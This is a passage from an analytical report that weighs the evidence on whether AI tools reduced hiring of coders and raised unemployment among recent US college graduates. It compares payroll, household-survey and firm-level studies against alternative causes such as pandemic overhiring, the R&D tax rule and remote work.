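The weakest part of the estimate is its definition of coders. Crane and Soto repeated the analysis with groups about 25 percent smaller and larger, and with half and twice the original number. Most of the estimates stayed negative but often lost statistical significance. They write that they took care to define a group large enough to measure and focused enough to show an effect, so they would not necessarily expect the result to hold under a different definition.

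That defense is fair for the larger groups, where less exposed workers dilute the result, but weaker for the smaller ones. Halving the group leaves mainly programmers, software developers and network administrators, whom AI coding tools should affect most. Their slowdown is only 1.2 points and barely significant, and it becomes a 1.7-point acceleration when 2022 and 2023 are excluded. When Crane and Soto drop only software developers, the slowdown grows to 4.2 points. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to lie outside the core programming jobs. This agrees with job postings on Indeed in the year before the speech, which held up better in software development than in data and IT work.

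The timing also matches ChatGPT's release only loosely. The gap between coders and the counterfactual widens noticeably only in mid-2024, a year and a half after the release. Crane and Soto find the delay plausible, because firms would have watched the models improve before changing their hiring. But a statistical test that does not specify break dates in advance finds a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It also finds breaks in March 2020 and, for no clear reason, in October 2017. The June 2022 break would fit the arrival of GitHub Copilot, though few firms can have cut hiring because of it so early. Crane and Soto think it more likely that the test merged the end of the pandemic disruption with a later break after ChatGPT. The data are too noisy to rule out either explanation.

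The wage evidence is inconclusive. Pay might be expected to weaken if employers wanted fewer coders, but average coder wages show no break in 2022. Crane and Soto note that hiring fewer juniors could hide a fall in wages, since the remaining workforce would be older and better paid.

The counterfactual benchmark also seems to have grown too fast. In the table, coders were falling behind their industries by 1 percent a year even before ChatGPT, which is odd for a booming occupation. The least exposed jobs were apparently falling behind theirs by almost 4 percent a year, which is even harder to believe.

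A comparison with the payroll survey supports the same conclusion. Subtracting the relative growth rates in the table from the actual ones gives the benchmark's growth, which for coder-intensive industries was 8.5 percent a year before ChatGPT and 5.8 percent after. In the payroll survey, which Crane and Soto consider the better measure of employment levels, employment in a similar set of industries grew 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and shrank 1 percent a year after ChatGPT.

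Sampling error is a likely cause of coders' earlier lag. For example, two equally weighted industries might each stay at 100 jobs while the survey wrongly records 110 in one of them for a single month. Average growth would then be +5.0 percent that month and −4.5 percent the next, leaving the chained index at 100.2 instead of 100. An undercount also leaves the index slightly too high, and such errors add up over eleven years of monthly data. Consistent with this, the lag vanishes when Crane and Soto merge small industries into larger groups with less sampling error, and it becomes a lead of 1.8 percent a year when they include coders in industry growth.

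If the benchmark were too fast by the same amount throughout, the before-and-after comparison would not change, and the steady trend of the least exposed jobs suggests this is roughly true. For coder-intensive industries, though, the two surveys also show different slowdowns, 2.7 points in the benchmark and 4.8 in the payroll figures. Coders hold over a quarter of the jobs in these industries. Excluding coders, employment growth slowed by roughly 4 points, which would leave about 2 points specific to coders, rather than the 3.6 in the table. This check is rough because the two sets of industries don't match exactly, but it suggests that more of the slowdown came from the industries than the main estimate implies.

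### Pandemic overhiring

Technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic, when people moved much of their working and social lives online, and later found they had more staff than they needed. Employment growth in coder-intensive industries rose to 4.7 percent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, while private employment as a whole grew by 0.7 percent, so a later slowdown in those industries was to be expected.

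Crane and Soto tested this by comparing each industry's growth since 2020 with its growth from 2016 to 2019. Industries that had been growing fast generally continued to do so, but somewhat more slowly. The coder-intensive group fit that pattern exactly up to July 2025, so its level of employment can be explained by a correction for overhiring, without any effect from AI.

Crane and Soto argue that the industry benchmark already accounts for overhiring. If a software company hired too many people of all kinds and then stopped, coders would remain the same share of its staff. But if companies had overhired coders in particular, that share would fall as they corrected the mistake, and the method would count the decline as an occupation-specific shock. Crane and Soto have some evidence against this. By late 2022, coder employment had only returned to its pre-pandemic trend, so there was no obvious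 surplus to cut.

The same trend casts some doubt on the half-million figure. Crane and Soto observe that coder employment has stayed fairly close to its 2016 to 2019 trend, which they describe as linear, so few jobs are missing relative to that trend. An occupation that adds the same number of jobs each year grows by a shrinking percentage. For example, 200,000 jobs are 5.0 percent of 4 million but only 3.5 percent of 5.7 million. Some of the fall in percentage growth might therefore have happened without any shock.

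A Brookings review of the research on AI and jobs treats overhiring as a general problem for studies that compare occupations. Jobs that AI can do may also be jobs in which firms overhired, or jobs that people can do remotely, and either could explain why they have fared differently from other jobs. The review adds that chief executives have a motive to blame AI for a hiring freeze, since that is more flattering than admitting they hired too many people.

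### The R&D tax rule

A change in tax law is harder to dismiss, because it raised the cost of employing developers but not most other staff. Until 2022, companies could deduct research and development costs in the year they paid them. The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act required them, from 2022, to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad. The law treats software development, including developers' salaries, as a research cost.

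Under the old rule, a small company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no profit and owed no tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of that spending in the first year (one-fifth, halved because the law counted the spending from the middle of the year). It would therefore have owed 21 percent of $900,000, or $189,000, the figure The Pragmatic Engineer gives for such a firm.

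The burden was temporary for a company whose spending stayed level. Its deductions would equal 30 percent of annual costs in the second year, 50 percent in the third and 100 percent by the sixth, so 2022 and 2023 were the hardest years. That timing fits the June 2022 break fairly well, but it fits the widening of the gap in mid-2024 poorly unless firms were slow to react.

Researchers disagree about how much the rule mattered. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *American innovation got slammed by the “temporary” end of a key tax* describes work by Rebecca Lester, a senior fellow at the institute, who found that companies sharply cut R&D spending. Crane and Soto cite the study by Lester and two colleagues, but they also cite one by Wendi Du and Dongmei Li, who used a broader sample and a longer period and found no fall in companies' internal R&D. Guesses about job losses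 vary even more. LeadDev's *What the end of Section 174 means for software developer hiring* (2025) quotes a policy analyst who put the loss at up to 20,000 jobs and a venture capitalist who put it at half a million. If the higher figure were right, the tax rule alone would account for the entire shortfall that Crane and Soto found.

Crane and Soto reply that coders also lost ground, by 3.0 points a year, outside the coder-intensive industries, where the rule should matter less. This only partly answers the objection, because a bank that writes its own software also had to deduct its developers' salaries over five years. The bank could absorb the cost more easily than a start-up could, but hiring a developer had still become more expensive relative to hiring a loan officer, which would show up as a coder-specific shock.

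Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?* (Britton, 2025) reports that companies can again deduct domestic research costs immediately, for tax years that began after 31 December 2024. Small businesses also got retroactive relief. If the tax rule was holding back coder employment and AI was not, employment should pick up after the reversal. Crane and Soto's data end only about six months after the change, which is too soon to tell. Software postings recovered modestly over the following year, which could reflect the tax change but has several other possible explanations.

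### Evidence from inside firms

In their November 2026 paper, Carollo, Crane and their colleagues see evidence of some effect on early-career workers and "some narrow occupations" but expect most of the transition to come later. Other researchers have studied the companies that adopted AI coding tools, so they do not have to infer AI's role from a date.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. They completed a first version in January, before Cook's speech, and revised it in August. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With agents, this was because people still had to check the code. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. If this is typical, firms may need fewer hours to write a program without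 needing many fewer coders.

The study that bears most directly on Crane and Soto's estimate is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which appeared in November. It examined GitHub Copilot at 5,414 large companies that employ 38 percent of the US programming workforce. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Early adopters of Copilot differed from other companies, including by hiring unusually fast in 2021, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the date when each company was due to review its existing GitHub contract. These dates were already fixed when the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023, and a review made Copilot easier to buy. Companies with an early review therefore tended to get Copilot sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

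A year after the review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical staff per month. Raymond and Dillon infer that at companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, it cut quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people to 39. They found no increase in departures and no change in the total number of technical staff.

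This is better evidence than Crane and Soto's that AI tools reduce demand for new coders, because it is based on actual purchases of the tool. It also weakens the case for attributing the whole slowdown to AI, because technical hiring at these companies began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon conclude that an economic contraction specific to these occupations explains at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. They warn that researchers who compare occupations by AI exposure may mistake such a contraction for an effect of AI. Crane and Soto could have made that mistake, because their benchmark removes only the changes in employment that coders share with their industries.

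The lack of any effect on headcount seems to contradict Crane and Soto, but the period may have been too short for one to appear. Technical staff make up 12.6 percent of employment at these companies, or about 1,000 people at an average one, so sixteen fewer hires a quarter is about 1.5 percent of them. If departures did not change, a reduction of that size would be hard to see in the first year, but after several years the company would have noticeably fewer coders than it otherwise would. The data stop in June 2025, before the business versions of Claude Code and the rival coding tool Cursor came out, so they cannot show whether that happened.

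## Why unemployment rose among recent graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the latest figure available when Cook spoke. The cause is hard to establish because young graduates had been finding jobs more and more slowly since about 2000, and employers of all kinds were hiring little in 2025. Researchers who have looked for an additional effect of AI in the household survey disagree about whether it appears and, if so, where.

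### The New York Fed's figures

Most reporting on graduate unemployment draws on *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, a web page that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York updates every quarter. The bank calculates unemployment rates from the household survey and compares recent graduates, aged 22 to 27, with all workers aged 16 to 65, all college graduates aged 22 to 65, and people aged 22 to 27 without a bachelor's degree (New York Fed, 2026).

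The figures exclude anyone enrolled in school. The bank adjusts for seasonal swings and averages each reading over three months. It estimated the October 2025 figure because there was no household survey that month.

| Period | Unemployment rate of recent graduates (percent) |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6 |
| Start of 2025 | 4.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (latest when Cook spoke) | 5.7 |
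| March 2026 | 5.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2 |

The two March figures come from a New York Fed media advisory (2026). The early 2025 figure comes from UDLAP, a Mexican university, and the latest comes from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

The unemployment rate among recent graduates rose by almost a percentage point during 2025 and fell by half a point over the next three quarters. Because the group is so small, both changes may be partly noise, but the longer increase is too large to dismiss as noise. Ember's New York Times article *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years* (2026) described the rate as up sharply over the three years to the end of 2025, which fits Cook's "last few years".

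PNPI's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (2020) puts the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 3.9 percent in December 2019. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New college grads face a tough job market* (2026), gives 3.6 percent for the same month, based on current data. The figures come from different data releases, so comparing the older one with a current rate would understate the increase.

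In December 2025, the unemployment rate was 5.6 percent for recent graduates and 4.2 percent for all workers. It was 3.1 percent for college graduates of all ages, according to Ngo (2026), in *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*. Young people without a degree had a higher rate than recent graduates, at 6.5 percent in December 2019, as first published, and about 7 percent in mid-2026 according to Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. A degree therefore still lowers a young person's risk of unemployment, though by less than it used to.

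The New York Fed also publishes an underemployment rate, the share of employed graduates whose jobs typically don't require a degree. It counts a job as requiring one if at least half of the people doing it say a bachelor's degree is necessary. In late 2025, 42.5 percent of employed recent graduates were underemployed, the highest rate since 2020. Some well-paid occupations fall below the 50 percent line, so not all of these graduates were badly paid.

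Underemployment was 42.5 percent in both late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so the fall in unemployment barely raised the share of recent graduates in jobs that need a degree. Of every 100 recent graduates in the labor force, about 54.2 had such a job in late 2025 (94.3 employed × 0.575) and about 54.5 had one in the third quarter of 2026.

### Computer science and other majors

If AI were keeping beginners out of coding, unemployment should have risen among people who studied coding. The New York Fed publishes unemployment rates by major once a year. The table it released on 4 February 2026, shortly before Cook's speech, covers 2024. It uses the American Community Survey, a larger Census Bureau survey that asks about fields of study. The trade site Techstrong.it compared the table with the previous year's.

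| Major | 2023 (percent) | 2024 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Philosophy | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Recent computer engineering graduates had an unemployment rate of 7.8 percent in 2024, the second-highest of any major after anthropology at 7.9 percent. The right benchmark is the 4.2 percent rate for all majors. Ngo's article instead puts the 7.8 percent next to a 5.6 percent rate for all recent graduates, which comes from a different survey and a later year. This makes computer engineering graduates look closer to the average than they were.

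The more serious problem is sample size. *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, calculates margins of error for the 2023 table. The published unemployment rate for computer engineering was 7.5 percent, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. For physics, the range was 2 to 12 percent. The jump in philosophy, twice as large as the one in computer science, probably reflects the same problem.

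Pooling similar majors makes the estimates somewhat more reliable. Across six computer and information science majors, EIG found that recent graduates' unemployment rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023. Software job postings collapsed in those years, and much of the collapse came before ChatGPT was released. CBS News reported that the New York Fed's researchers attributed the scarcity of technology jobs to employers pulling back after expanding too quickly in the pandemic.

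EIG also points out that 90 percent of these computing graduates had a job in 2023, down more than a percentage point from 2022 but well above the level in the decade before the pandemic. Unlike the unemployment rate, the employment share can't improve just because people stop looking for work. In the household survey, EIG found that the number of young graduates in computer occupations stopped growing for much of 2023 and 2024, then possibly picked up again.

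Computing graduates probably had higher unemployment than other graduates by 2024, and their position had worsened since 2022. The table can't show whether it worsened further in 2025, when AI coding tools improved greatly and the unemployment rate for all recent graduates rose.

### The advantage that graduates lost before ChatGPT

In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates usually had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, according to the New York Fed chart in Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026). Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy organization SSTI, finds that this reversed in October 2018. Olson, who uses a twelve-month average, dates the reversal to early 2019. Both dates fall before the pandemic and about four years before ChatGPT's release.

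The gap between the two rates grew from zero when they crossed to 1.4 points by December 2025, and in June 2026 Olson described it as the widest on record. A trend that began before 2019 may account for some of that widening. Later events may also have contributed, and the early date doesn't show how much.

Graduates' unemployment advantage over young people who did not go to college also began shrinking early. According to Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, graduates' unemployment rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of their non-college peers in 2006, 2.4 points lower in 2019 and 1.9 points lower in early 2025. About three-quarters of the narrowing had happened by 2019.

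Some of the rise in graduates' unemployment relative to non-graduates' may reflect non-graduates giving up the job search, which lowers their unemployment rate. Waldron found that labor force participation fell by 2.6 percentage points among young people without college between 2006 and 2025, but by only 0.8 points among young graduates.

### How unemployment rises without extra layoffs

Graduates' unemployment rose even though, as Cook noted, layoffs remained subdued. Slower job-finding can raise unemployment by itself.

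Call the separation rate s, the job-finding rate f and the unemployment rate u. Each month a share s of employed people become unemployed, and a share f of unemployed people find work. Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u

u = s ÷ (s + f)

With a separation rate of 1.5 percent and a job-finding rate of 30 percent, unemployment settles at 1.5 ÷ 31.5, or 4.8 percent. If the job-finding rate drops to 25 percent, unemployment settles at 1.5 ÷ 26.5, or 5.7 percent, with no increase in layoffs.

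For example, suppose a labor force of 10,000 starts with 476 people unemployed. Each month, 143 of them find work and 143 employed people lose their jobs. When the job-finding rate drops, only 119 find work in the first month while 143 still lose their jobs, so unemployment rises to 500. It keeps rising towards 566 in smaller and smaller steps, and most of the increase comes within six months. The average search lengthens from 3.3 months to 4.

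The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labor force, so it misses the many graduates who start looking for work straight from university.

The Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, November 2025) uses household survey records from 1976 to 2025 to measure these flows for people aged 22 to 27. The entry rate is the number of newly unemployed people, including those who have just started looking for work, divided by the number employed. The exit rate is the share of unemployed people who find work or stop looking. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's averages.

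| | Entry rate (%) | Exit rate (%) | Implied unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, 1976–2000 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 3.7 |
| College graduates, year to June 2025 | 1.9 | 37.1 | 4.9 |
| High school graduates, 1976–2000 | 3.9 | 41.2 | 8.6 |
| High school graduates, year to June 2025 | 3.9 | 41.5 | 8.6 |

For college graduates, the formula implies a 2025 unemployment rate close to the 4.8 percent in the New York Fed series at the start of that year. Slower exit from unemployment accounts for about four-fifths of the increase since 1976–2000, because the entry rate hardly changed. The formula works less well for high school graduates. It implies that their unemployment rate was still 3.7 points above college graduates' in 2025, but the measured gap was 2.5 points.

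A lower exit rate from unemployment could mean that fewer people found jobs or that fewer gave up looking. Cline and Kaymak found that the rate of giving up followed the same trend among college and high school graduates. The difference came from the job-finding rate, which fell among college graduates from about 2000 but held up among high school graduates, apart from a long slump after 2008. By about 2019, the two groups were finding jobs at similar rates.

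Cline and Kaymak suggest that universities kept producing more graduates after technology had stopped favoring graduates over other workers. Whether or not they are right, generative AI can't have caused the decline, which began two decades before ChatGPT.

AI could still have made the decline worse, but the Cleveland Fed's long-run trend is poorly suited to showing this. Each point on the trend line averages the nearest half of a sample that spans almost fifty years, which would blur any change that began in 2022. The gap in unemployment between high school and college graduates is more informative about recent years. Averaged over twelve months, it reached a record low of 2.4 percentage points in March 2024 and was 2.5 points in July 2025. Unemployment therefore moved about as much among high school graduates as among college graduates over those sixteen months, which points to a general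 slowdown in hiring rather than a problem specific to people with degrees.

### Did exposed occupations do worse?

A stronger test compares young people in occupations whose work AI can do with young people in other occupations. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Dallas Fed published such a comparison in January 2026, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They wanted to see whether the household survey also showed the decline in young people's employment that Stanford researchers had found in payroll records.

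They sorted occupations into thirds by the judged exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, and workers into two age groups, 20 to 24 and 25 to 55. They averaged the data over twelve months because the groups were small. For younger workers, the employment share of the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment in the other five groups rose or stayed roughly steady.

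Layoffs did not explain the slip, since young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Nor did Atkinson and Yamco find that unemployed people had particular trouble getting exposed jobs, because job-finding had fallen in all six groups. But among young people who had just entered the labor force, the share who found work within their first month held steady for the least exposed occupations and declined for the others. For the most exposed, it had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023.

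Even if every young worker missing from these jobs had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Young workers are about 9 percent of the labor force, and 9 percent of 0.9 points is 0.08. Atkinson and Yamco also warn that the pattern may have another cause correlated with AI exposure, such as education.

Their study offers limited evidence about recent graduates because its age group excludes graduates aged 25 to 27 and includes many people who never went to college. The most common jobs in the exposed third are retail supervisor, secretary and customer service representative, which are not the careers most students have in mind when they enroll.

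Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reached a similar result in March 2026, after the speech. They also used the household survey, but their exposure measure took account of how people actually use Anthropic's chatbot. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 were starting about 14 percent fewer jobs in those occupations than in 2022, but the drop was only just statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI's effects on jobs, though the similarity to the Dallas Fed's result is some reassurance.

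By November 2026 there was also evidence of higher unemployment. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in those occupations were taking longer to find work, but workers were not losing their jobs faster. Kaymak had earlier traced graduates' slower job-finding back to 2000. The two findings are compatible because a long decline in job-finding can get steeper for a new reason.

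The Richmond Fed found something similar among workers of all ages. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, published in August, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) report that job-finding had declined most among people who were both strongly attached to the labor force and in highly exposed occupations. But less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the overall decline since mid-2023, so Borovičková and Macaluso call AI exposure "important but not dominant".

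In a companion article, the Richmond Fed reported that the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points from November 2022 to September 2025 among workers strongly attached to the labor market, but by only 2 points among other workers. If AI had mainly reduced hiring of newcomers, one would not expect the rate to have fallen so much more for strongly attached workers.

All these studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, so they share the weakness that Raymond and Dillon identified in research on coders. If exposed occupations slump for other reasons, the slump can look like an effect of AI.

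### People with no occupation

The Dallas and Cleveland studies disagree about whether unemployed people in AI-exposed occupations are finding jobs more slowly than others. The disagreement may come from the dates, since the Dallas data end in September 2025, and also from how the researchers classified unemployed people by occupation.

The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, if they had one. An accounting graduate who waited tables at university and can't find accounting work is therefore counted as an unemployed waitress. If AI had closed off accounting jobs, her unemployment would raise the rate for restaurant work, where AI exposure is low. Comparing unemployment rates by occupation could then miss AI's effect on graduates or even show the opposite.

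For this reason, Atkinson and Yamco avoid using unemployed people's last jobs to measure exposure. They look instead at the jobs that young people find when they enter the labor force. But entrants who don't find work have no job to classify, so it is impossible to tell how many of them were seeking exposed occupations. Suppose that 20 of every 100 entrants used to start in exposed jobs within a month and now only 17 do. Employers may have turned three people away, or three more people may have chosen a less exposed occupation, such as nursing.

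The last-job rule affects Kaymak's result as well, which therefore says little about graduates still looking for a first job in their field.

A graduate's major would be a better guide to the job she wants, but the household survey doesn't ask about it. A larger survey does, but it has too few people in each field. Majors also predict occupations only loosely. By EIG's count, people who majored in computer and information science hold only about 30 percent of jobs in computer occupations.

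Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, largely avoid the problem by comparing whole groups. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and when, they argue, workplace use of AI may first have been widespread enough to have visible effects. They define recent graduates more narrowly than the New York Fed does, as people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are not enrolled in school.

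Unemployment among recent graduates is always higher in summer, by nearly two percentage points, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and the rate had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the result.

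This is good evidence against the sudden collapse that several business leaders had predicted for 2026. It is weaker evidence against a gradual effect, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had already been raising graduates' unemployment in 2024 and 2025, those years would be a poor baseline. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the pandemic makes it difficult to choose a base year, and they present their work as descriptive rather than causal.

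### Slow hiring and remote work

The leading alternative to AI as an explanation is that employers of all kinds were hiring little, which is hardest on people looking for a first job. Ember reported in March 2026 that many economists thought this mattered more than AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also attributes the rise to low hiring. It argues that a structural change such as AI is an unlikely cause because hiring was weak across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. The information sector, where one might expect AI to matter most, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates.

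The slowdown was broad, which is strong evidence that AI did not cause most of it. The information-sector figure is weaker evidence, because junior analysts at insurers and paralegals at law firms may also do work that AI can do.

Slow hiring also doesn't explain why unemployment among recent graduates has risen so far above the average. Part of the reason is presumably that more of them are new to the labor market. Ember gives two other reasons: hiring weakened most in fields that attract graduates, such as technology, media, accounting and consulting, and older white-collar workers are retiring later, which leaves fewer vacancies at lower levels.

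New York Fed economists proposed another cause in research published on 1 June 2026. They argue that employers are reluctant to hire beginners into remote teams because it is hard to train them from a distance. Remote work accounts for 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling*.

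That percentage is a share of a fairly small rise. FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* reports that the researchers studied graduates under 29, whose average unemployment rate rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25. Remote work would therefore explain about 0.4 points (64 percent of 0.6). The better-known series for ages 22 to 27 rose by 2 points between March 2019 and March 2026. The two rises differ partly because the 2022–25 average includes the good years just after the pandemic. Remote work could explain most of the increase in the average and still leave much of the deterioration in 2025 unexplained.

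The effect of remote work is also hard to separate from that of AI, because many jobs that people can do from home consist of writing, analysis or programming, which language models can do too. Fairlie and Wu tried to separate the two by checking whether unemployment in summer 2026 was higher in occupations with more AI exposure or with more scope for remote work. They report some evidence of a link with remote work, but none of a link with AI exposure.

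## Are employers hiring fewer beginners because of AI?

Cook said that some employers are using AI for tasks that entry-level staff used to do. The direct evidence of this comes mostly from a small minority of companies. Payroll records show that large American employers have been hiring fewer young people for the jobs that AI can do best. Researchers still disagree about how much of that decline AI caused, because employers began advertising fewer of those jobs in the spring of 2022, when interest rates were rising and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

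### Which employers use AI for beginners' tasks

Surveys measure how many businesses use AI but rarely cover whose work it has taken over. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note published a month after Cook's speech, reports that about 10 percent had and 14 percent expected to within six months. The question missed companies that used AI only for other purposes, such as bookkeeping, and the reported share rose when the Bureau began asking about all business functions. In a mid-2025 survey cited in the note, a much larger share of individual workers, 46 percent, said they used language models at work.

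The New York Fed's regional business surveys come closer to Cook's point. Liu and Webber report that very few of the surveyed firms had laid anyone off because of AI over the previous year, but that firms expected AI to lead to more layoffs and less hiring in the future.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) lists several prominent American companies that changed their hiring in early 2023 and gave generative AI as the reason. It also quotes an executive at the recruiting firm Hirewell, who told the Wall Street Journal in July 2025 that marketing agencies "have all but stopped requesting entry-level staff". Such statements need some caution because executives have a motive to blame AI.

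Job advertisements offer more systematic evidence. In a May 2026 revision of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,000 postings from 1,000 firms to O*NET's standard list of tasks. They checked which tasks had become rarer since ChatGPT's release. At companies that had adopted generative AI, tasks became about 4 percent rarer in junior advertisements, relative to other companies, for each standard deviation increase in the task's AI exposure score. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17 percent. Senior advertisements showed no such decline.

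This finding is the closest anyone has come to measuring what Cook described. It is only marginally significant, and an employer can drop a task from an advertisement without giving it to AI. The evidence is still good enough to support Cook's statement, which was only about "some employers."

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for employers with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to compare young people in jobs exposed to AI with everyone else. The three Stanford researchers published the first version in August 2025. A November revision was current when Cook spoke, and the 2026 revision has data up to June 2026.

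The researchers follow the same firms every month from January 2021, so that new ADP customers are not mistaken for new hiring. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers divide these employees into six age groups, the youngest aged 22 to 25, and sort occupations into fifths using the judged exposure score from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group, November 2022 | Change in employment to June 2026 |
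|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

Employment in the exposed jobs is at 89 percent of its November 2022 level. If it had also grown by 10 percent, it would be at 110 percent, so it is 19 percent lower than it would have been (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs.

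Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find widespread job losses either. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4 percent. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Layoffs can't explain why their numbers fell, because young people in those jobs became less likely to leave their employer, as did those in other jobs.

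Young software developers are the most familiar case. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, called the fall in these developers' employment "precipitous" but attributed it to several causes, not just AI. The gap is almost the same when all computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded, so neither pandemic overhiring in that industry nor the R&D tax rule can account for most of it.

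ADP's records also show weaker developer employment than official statistics do. ADP Research reported that the United States employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. In the household survey, employment of coders, a broader group, was growing by nearly 5 percent a year before ChatGPT's release.

### Why a 19 percent gap is not a count of lost jobs

The 19 percent figure compares two groups of jobs, so it does not measure how many jobs disappeared. In each of these invented cases, young people start with 1,000 jobs that are exposed to AI and 1,000 that are less exposed.

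| | Exposed jobs at the end | Less exposed jobs at the end | Gap | Change in all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs disappear | 810 | 1,000 | 19% | −190 |
| Young people take other jobs instead | 895 | 1,105 | 19% | 0 |
| Both groups grow, at different speeds | 1,053 | 1,300 | 19% | +353 |

When young people take less exposed jobs instead, each of the 105 who switch widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed jobs and by raising growth in the less exposed jobs that serve as the benchmark.

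The ADP figures look most like this case, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent. The change may still have hurt young workers. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11 percent, and a graduate who trained as an accountant may not want the job she took instead.

### Comparing jobs within the same company

Young people in exposed jobs may happen to work for companies that ran into trouble. To allow for this, the Stanford researchers also compare different kinds of jobs at the same firm in the same month. Their model has this form:

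ln(expected number of young workers) = A(firm, exposure group) + B(firm, month) + C(exposure group, month)

A accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs. B accounts for anything that changes a firm's employment of young workers by the same proportion in every kind of job in a given month. If a bank cuts its young staff by 10 percent in every kind of job, B accounts for the whole cut. C, the estimate of interest, is the change in young workers' employment in more exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed ones, that remains after accounting for A and B.

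The first version led with this estimate, a 13 percent relative decline, and the November version raised it to 16 percent. For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in many missing titles, which affected about 30 percent of the sample. The estimates then changed considerably.

| Fall within firms, ages 22–25 | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
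|---|---|---|
| First version, as the revision reports it | 11% | 10% |
| Same sample rules, data to June 2026 | 5% (not significant) | 12% |
| Looser sample rules, data to June 2026 | 7% | 11% |

These percentages come from converting the revision's logarithmic estimates. The revision's figure for the first version is slightly below the 13 percent in the original abstract.

The estimated decline in the most exposed jobs is now about half as large as in the first version and may be zero, though the decline in the second most exposed fifth remains. The revision instead leads with the 19 percent gap, which requires no model but does not remove shocks to particular firms. The 13 percent reported in 2025 articles and the 19 percent reported in 2026 articles are different measures. The gap on the simpler measure, now 19 percent, was already 15 percent in July 2025.

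It has therefore widened by about 0.4 points a month since then, slightly less than the half point Fortune (2026) reported in June.

### Education, remote work and the pandemic boom

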